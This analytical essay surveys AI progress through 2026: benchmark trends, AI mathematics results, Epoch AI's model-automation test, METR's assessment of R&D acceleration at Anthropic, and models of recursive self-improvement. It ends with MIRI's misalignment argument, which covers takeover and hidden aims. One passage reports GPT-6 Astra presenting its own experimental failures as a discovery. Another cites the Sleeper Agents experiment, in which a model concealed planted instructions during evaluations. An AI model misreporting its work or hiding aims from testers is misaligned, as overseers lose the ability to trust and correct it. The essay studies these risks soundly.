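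GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 169, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Scores therefore rose by about 24 points in 29 months, then by 19 in the next 14. Epoch AI has refitted the index since 2025, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a plateau. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to early 2024.

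The points have no natural unit, so a rise from 150 to 160 need not be as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150. A single score also hides differences between subjects. When Astra led the index with 166, before later results raised its score, it had 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Both the index and the time horizon rely heavily on technical problems with clear answers, which developers train for, so the acceleration they both show is less well confirmed than it looks.

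Models still have room to improve on some tests. In six months, leading models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model wins 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because models can't have memorised the answers to open problems. In 2023, people mocked language models for failing to multiply numbers reliably (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In August 2026, an early version of Astra solved ten open research problems using about $2,000 of tokens, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten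 Major Open Mathematics Problems* (Zvi Mowshowitz).

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Of all the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. The average result took an ordinary ChatGPT Pro model about three hours of computing, so OpenAI did not need a huge swarm of agents for each one.

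The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Four days later OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, which computers perform constantly, including when they run language models. The method taught in schools takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. Decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. OpenAI's proof puts the limit at exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would reduce a trillion steps to about a billion. This estimate ignores the fixed overhead that usually makes such methods useless in practice.

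In December djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes be done by brute-force search. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the previous decade.

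These results are strong evidence against the idea that human writing sets a ceiling on what models can do, and many mathematicians had not expected them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the October theorems was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised his own technique in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated to him. His example suggests that the model was recombining human ideas, as sceptics had expected, but that recombination can achieve much more than they thought.

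OpenAI set its model about 4,000 problems, and it succeeded on about 9% of them, including partial results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects the ideas to become useful once people understand them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), written before the October results, called an acceleration in mathematics likely but said its value was hard to measure. Models will also solve famous problems at a slower rate once the more tractable ones are gone, but that would not show that the models had stopped improving.

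### Six models at work for Epoch AI

Epoch AI has published two rounds of its test of how well AI models do its own staff's work. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff marked the work against a list of requirements, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

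*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. For the November round, Hong reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These two newer models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index does not reflect their 17-point difference on this kind of work. Two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analysing a data centre, which is still below the employee standard.

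The models' research had weaknesses that knowing more facts would not fix. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which limits how much they can improve by checking their own work. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models.

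It's hard to tell from an average of 65% or 82% how far a model is from the goal, because small gains compound across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long task. If each task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each requirement 65% of the time would complete about 1% of tasks. At 82% it would complete about 14%, and at 95% about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model could still stay unusable for a long time and then become useful quite quickly. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Epoch AI dropped from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

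These percentages come from a few tasks at one organisation, marked by its own staff, so their exact values aren't very reliable. The pattern is more convincing because other observers report it too. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there but still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

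### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters as a group have underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and subject experts about the future of AI, and three years later it checked their answers. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts about 25%.

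Predictions of a plateau have done no better so far. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the late-2024 reports of a stall came during the faster trend. His argument for adding symbolic tools has held up better than the claim in his title, since models still make unpredictable mistakes and the Riemann proof relied on Lean.

Some predictions of rapid progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. The scenario required models to score 85% on a software engineering benchmark by the end of August 2025, but when tdko checked that month, they had reached 75%. On tdko's graph, the scenario's fastest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but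 Opus 4.6 was at about one hour in February 2026. If Todd's estimate of six hours for Mythos in April is right, though, the models were only a few months behind.

A forecast can therefore predict too much progress by a particular month and still describe the next few years better than a cautious one. We can't learn much about superintelligence from this record, however, because all the predictions that anyone has been able to check concern test scores, and most of those tests have clear answers.

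### What it takes to extend the trend

If the horizon was 14 hours in February 2026 and a person works about 2,000 hours a year, the horizon has to double about seven times to reach a year of work. This would happen in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in the late summer of 2028 at 131 days, and at the end of 2029 at 196 days. If the true starting point were only seven hours, each date would be later by one doubling, or three to six and a half months. The conclusion that year-long tasks come within reach by about 2030 therefore depends much more on whether the trend continues than on errors of measurement.

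METR finds that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It can't rule out an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Before the leveling off begins, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the final level, so we can't use past horizons to predict where a plateau would be. Evidence about a plateau has to come from the inputs to AI development. Growth in training compute will probably slow once developers reach the limits on chips and the length of training runs. Anyone who extends the recent trend to 2029 is assuming that better methods will make up for this slowdown, or that the extra compute matters less than it used to.

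The trend could also get steeper. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that evaluators already see this happening at one company. Todd describes a common argument that time horizons will start growing faster because an agent that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers who handle tasks lasting weeks can't automatically run projects lasting years. This is a good objection because longer projects require different decisions, such as what to build and when to abandon a plan.

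METR's measure largely leaves out decisions of this kind. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR times people who are new to each task, so a horizon of eight hours means eight hours of a new contractor's work, which an experienced employee might finish much sooner. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

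If models start from a lower level on open-ended work but improve at the same rate, the gap is only a delay. A field with a horizon a hundred times shorter would be less than seven doublings behind, or about 20 months at the fastest rate and three and a half years at the slowest. But if progress depends on automatic checks, as it does in much of reinforcement learning, the gap could widen while benchmark scores keep rising. Fable reached 82% in Epoch AI's test, up from 65% for its predecessor about a month earlier. If the two rounds of the test are comparable, this suggests that models are improving at open-ended work too, but two rounds are too few to show whether that work is catching up.

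## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress

The trend in time horizons could also get steeper because AI systems are taking over some of the work of improving AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites company figures showing that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Over the summer, use of coding agents by the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000. If models find better ways to build models, progress could speed up even while the growth in chips slows.

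The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). People now distinguish two claims that Good combined. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. An intelligence explosion also requires each round of progress to come faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement could happen without an intelligence explosion, because each new improvement could be so much harder to find that even a smarter machine takes longer to find it.

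### The loop and where it can break

A company starts by running many copies of its best model as researchers. They suggest changes to the training method or the data, write the code, test the changes on small models and keep the ones that work. The company then uses these changes to train its next model. The new model does more research on the same chips, either because it is more capable or because it needs less computing power to run, and the company repeats the process with it.

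The first constraint is experiment compute, the chips needed to test ideas. If researchers have ten times as many ideas but no more chips, they must leave most ideas untested or test each one on a much smaller model. Small tests can mislead researchers. For example, a team that ran only small experiments would have underrated the transformer, because its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale.

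Training also takes time. If a full training run lasts three months, a company can train at most four successive generations a year, however quickly its researchers think. Better algorithms can shorten the run, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a stronger model.

Some research tasks are still hard to automate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Even a small share of work left to people can limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster.

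Finally, ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. For progress to speed up, the feedback loop has to be stronger than this effect, and economists have a fairly simple way to describe how the two compare.

### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Eth and Davidson assume the number of chips stays fixed, to isolate the effect of software. The key quantity in their model is *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research that people or machines have ever done to improve the software.

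Suppose that software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much new research as the previous doubling did. But during the previous doubling the software improved by a factor of 2^*r*, so the AI researchers now work 2^*r* times as fast. The time needed for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore:

2 / 2^*r* = 2^(1 − *r*)

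If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time and software improves exponentially. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and if *r* is below 1, each is slower. The table shows an example of each case, assuming the first doubling of effort takes a year.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.23 years |
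| Tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 30 years |
| Software improvement after ten doublings | 4,096-fold | 128-fold |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That can't happen, since there must be some limit to what software can get out of a given chip, and *r* would fall as researchers approached it. At *r* = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops. The two cases look fairly similar at first. The first three doublings take 2.6 years at *r* = 1.2 and 3.7 years at *r* = 0.7, so researchers might not be able to tell from an automated laboratory's early data which case it was in.

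Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. They conclude that the first fully automated AI researchers could produce much better systems within months, even without more chips.

This method has trouble separating the contribution of researchers from that of chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, which is 1.5 doublings a year. If the number of researchers doubled every year and accounted for all of this progress, *r* would be 1.5. But experiment compute was growing too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed that research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experiment compute tripled each year, this combined input doubled about 1.26 times a year, and each of those doublings produced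 about 1.19 doublings in efficiency. With the number of chips fixed, only labour can grow, and doubling labour produces 0.55 of a doubling in the combined input, so *r* falls to about 0.65.

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the same history can be consistent with progress that speeds up or progress that slows down. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. But this was also happening in the past, and it contributed to the historical progress. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, both before and after automation, *r* in this example rises only to about 0.77. A stronger reply is that a better model may be able to do research that no number of copies of the old one could have done, which the calculation leaves out.

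*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models improvements in AI capability and efficiency separately. More capable models can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient ones do more work per chip on the tasks they can already do. In the model, an intelligence explosion with fixed chips and human labour requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, the largest share of any factor. Published estimates of that rate range from about twofold to fiftyfold a year, so historical data alone are unlikely to settle whether an explosion would occur.

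### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Better evidence would come from inside a company that already uses AI heavily in its research. METR obtained some in 2026, when Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI development.

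METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the estimate from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use.

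The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

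The estimate also depends on models the public has not seen. Recent internal models helped raise it from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They also make it harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, as someone could from public models alone. The result surprised some specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

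METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change. The speed-up METR measured therefore came mostly from people working with AI, which is well short of the full automation in Eth and Davidson's model.

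*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take this central judgement largely on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

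METR and Anthropic may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Salvaggio points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, when a reputation for rapid progress was worth a great deal. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens for the work, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

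Anthropic's earlier statements make deliberate hype less likely. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A company trying to look as fast as possible would have had little reason to play down the chance that the figure was above 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning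 threshold.

The weakest part of the assessment is probably the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company also uses chips to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 1.46. When Tadepalli accounts for extra experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, because the company has not published how many chips it gave its researchers. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow the loop considerably.

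### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its headline figure understates how much AI is helping. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She means that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and programming in one day, which is worth more than having ten colleagues.

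Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth adds up on a logarithmic scale. If each had contributed half of past growth and training compute kept growing at its old pace, the contribution from algorithms would have to triple for total growth to double. Cotra puts the required increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measured speed-up and AI's part in it. Her arithmetic holds up well. With training compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms threefold, the contribution from algorithms would have to grow about 3.5 times as fast to double total growth. Her assumption that a point on a benchmark index always reflects the same proportional gain in effective compute is less certain.

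Next Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as separate inputs. If they matter equally, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress in algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar range, 3.5 to 7.4 times. Both calculations assume that experiment compute kept growing at its old pace. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as that pace implies, a threefold speed-up would take 4.5 times as much labour rather than nine. Tadepalli's objection therefore weakens Cotra's estimate as well as METR's.

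The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to "maybe" ten, but she doesn't derive the size of the increase and treats the figure as very uncertain.

A more cautious version of the calculation gives a much lower figure. If AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.9 times the earlier pace of progress, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is also the figure *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses. If algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress, Greenblatt's exponents imply that researchers must be about five times as fast to reach that pace. Replacing 1.9 with METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 lowers this to about 2.5 times. Neither estimate includes Cotra's allowance for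 ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, close to her own estimate. Such reports are poor evidence because it is hard to judge one's own speed. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do.

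Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used a more objective measure, the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers had spent half their time programming and AI helped with nothing else, their output would rise by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result is nearly the same whether programming and other work can replace each other easily or hardly at all. If they are poor substitutes, producing so much code means that programming became enormously faster and freed up time for other work, whereas if they are good substitutes, researchers spent more time programming.

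Some of the extra code may be padding, or tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 times. For the gain to be tenfold with the same amount of code, AI would have had to multiply the output of all other research work by about 12.5. Anthropic's models improved between spring and October, and by October AI may have been helping with far more than programming, so Kwa's figure doesn't refute Cotra's. But it makes a three- to sixfold gain easier to believe than a tenfold one.

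Cotra's reasoning is more convincing about the direction than about the number. Progress depends on several inputs, so if only one of them speeds up, it has to speed up by more than overall progress does. If making research five times faster less than doubles the rate of progress, the next doubling will also require a very large gain in research speed, unless the compute available for experiments grows too.

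### The case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary merely to stop progress from slowing. He adds that real research is much harder than the benchmarks on which models do well.

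To see what five to ten times means, suppose that each unit of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to a further *k* units. Those lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The loop sustains itself only when *k* reaches 1. If it is five to ten times too weak, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25. That is close to what Greenblatt expected before METR's report. By the same formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts *k* at about 0.41, so the loop would need to be only about two and a half times stronger to sustain itself. The figure for all developers puts *k* at about 0.24, so the loop would need to be about four times stronger.

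This conversion is crude, and Naam's full model may not translate exactly into a single *k*. Still, it suggests that METR's findings weaken his estimate without overturning his conclusion, because a loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to cause runaway acceleration. Naam argued partly from the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration, but his essay appeared more than a month before the assessment. He could still say that progress isn't running away, though it would now be harder to deny that it is accelerating. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

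*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. The strength of a feedback loop depends on the product of the elasticities along it, meaning the percentage by which each quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Because the elasticities are multiplied, diminishing returns can stop a loop that looks strong at most points. If a 1% better model does 2% more research, but 2% more research improves the next model by only 0.5%, each round of improvement is half the size of the last. By Wu's rough calculation, the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they seem to be getting stronger.

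That trend matters more for the forecast than the present value does. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement in AI feeds back into more of the process, so *k* should rise. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and chips may grow scarcer. Wu also considers that AI systems might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. METR's assessment can't rule this out, because it covers well-specified tasks. Such a narrow feedback loop could make the index rise faster while less well-defined abilities, such as choosing research goals, lag well behind.

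### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind's experience is evidence against a general acceleration. In October 2026 the company reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

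But less than two months later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the interview, which appeared on 29 November, he used the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such AI can be a major help, and let a company release models more often, without making the capability index rise faster. The situation may also have changed since the data for the October report were collected. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, so the October finding still deserves more weight.

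The contrast with Anthropic shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of progress. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but outside evaluators found that the pace had doubled at Anthropic, while the other company measured no change. Anthropic may have better models for this work, or may use them better. The two companies also use different indexes, and METR's lowest estimate for Anthropic, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend. There is good evidence that progress has accelerated at Anthropic, but much less evidence that it has accelerated across the industry.

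### Mathematics as a preview

Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because models had improved so quickly at mathematics.

Patel's analogy depends on the goals of research in mathematics and AI. Mathematicians value a proof mainly for the understanding it brings, so a machine that settles hundreds of conjectures without proposing a new theory leaves out much of what they value. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they will use one that works even if nobody knows why. He therefore expects the weaknesses of AI mathematicians to matter less in AI research. He agrees with Ord that there is little evidence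 that AI can ask powerful questions, but replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

He also thinks that researchers could have found many improvements in AI earlier than they did. They knew about attention, the transformer's core mechanism, before the transformer appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes that someone could have invented the transformer two years sooner. If other advances can also be found by combining known ideas and testing them patiently, many tireless AI agents should be good at finding them.

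The analogy is weaker for checking results. Checking a proof takes little time or computing power and gives a certain answer, but to check a new training method, researchers have to train models with it. That takes chips and time, and the result may not hold at a larger scale. A thousand agents with training ideas would also have to compete for the same chips, unlike a thousand agents attempting proofs. Models also had more trouble with the work of Epoch AI's own researchers, which is closer than proving conjectures to what AI companies do.

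Even so, this year's proofs surprised many mathematicians, which should make people more cautious about assuming that an ability AI now lacks will block progress. Some parts of AI research also have quick, reliable checks. For example, when an agent tries to make existing code run faster, a program can measure the result in minutes. Those parts will probably speed up first, and decisions about very large training runs will probably speed up last.

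### How far apart the forecasts are

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson, a co-author of the model built around *r*, considers what METR's findings mean for each stage of the loop. He writes that better models are producing extra research labour much faster than he had expected, but he has only slightly raised his estimate of how much extra labour helps without extra chips. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the extreme view that more labour is useless unless compute grows faster too, but not against the view that scarce compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. He thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

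Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, have moved further. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. They calculate that AI already speeds up progress as much as their scenario predicted for five months from now. Their calculation assumes METR's 80% is correct, so much of that lead disappears if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute.

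Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published in late November, is a discussion between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that their difference was not huge and that even a 20% chance justified serious preparation.

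Progress could also become much faster without an explosion. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundred times as much research labour on the same chips would make algorithms improve about 12.6 times as fast. If *r* were 0.7, progress would then slow down, but from a much faster pace than today's. Partly for this reason, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should focus on the explosion.

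## How a much more capable AI could cause human extinction

Whether AI progress speeds up or stays steady, anyone who argues that more capable systems could cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control needs to explain how. People have proposed several routes. In the best-known one, a misaligned system, which pursues aims its developers did not intend, overpowers humanity. People could also deliberately use AI to make weapons, or hand over so many decisions to it that they lose control without any attack. These routes require very different amounts of capability, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

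MIRI's *The Problem*, first published in February 2025, is the fullest statement of the misalignment argument. It argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals, that they would be the wrong goals, that it would therefore have a reason to wipe out humanity, and that it would succeed. The argument needs all four steps to reach its conclusion. MIRI wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until developers know how to align it.

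### From persistence to lasting goals

In MIRI's usage, a system has a goal if it keeps acting on the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels or wants anything. MIRI's example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plans when its opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. Long projects need similar persistence because things go wrong along the way. AI companies train their models to be persistent because customers will pay for it, and the growth in time horizons suggests that the training works.

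Stockfish also shows how this step could fail. It never tries to stop its operator from closing the laptop, even though closing it would end the game, because it only considers chess moves. An agent that works on a program for a week may likewise have a goal limited to that program and that week. MIRI's argument depends on a system whose goals extend far beyond any one task. Developers could try to avoid building one by dividing a large project into short tasks and giving each to a fresh copy of the model. But anyone who wants an AI to run a company for years has to give it broader aims, and its plans have to account for how other people might obstruct them.

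### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Developers don't write goals into a language model, and many different aims could produce the behaviour that training rewards. MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI thinks developers are so far from solving inner alignment that they can't yet cause harm by choosing a bad goal, because they couldn't get that goal into the system.

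Its main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left the most descendants, but most people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible. They have, for example, a taste for sweet and fatty food, which once went with good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. Similarly, a model could learn aims that agree with the intended ones during training but diverge from them once it has more options.

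Testing might not reveal whether a system would try to take over, because a system with no chance of succeeding might behave differently once it had one. A system with hidden aims would also have good reason to behave well until then. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model hid its secret instructions during evaluations. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment showed that a model can hide an aim, but not that ordinary training creates hidden aims.

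Safety may require less of an AI's motivations than MIRI thinks. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, responds to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He hopes developers can control the motives and options of AI systems well enough to have those systems help make the next generation safe. On this view, an AI wouldn't have to share human values, as long as it didn't seize power when it had a real opportunity.

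That is an easier target, but developers would still have to hit it before seeing how the system behaves when it could get away with a takeover. The evolution analogy doesn't settle whether they can, because developers, unlike natural selection, test a model, find faults and retrain it many times. However, they can correct only the faults they find, and a fix that works on a weak model may not work on a strong one.

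Much therefore depends on how long developers have to learn from systems that are almost dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* objected that MIRI's case relies on very fast progress. The commenter thought that if developers had three years to work on near-human systems, it would be far more complicated to say whether a takeover was likely.

### Does intelligence bring a drive for power?

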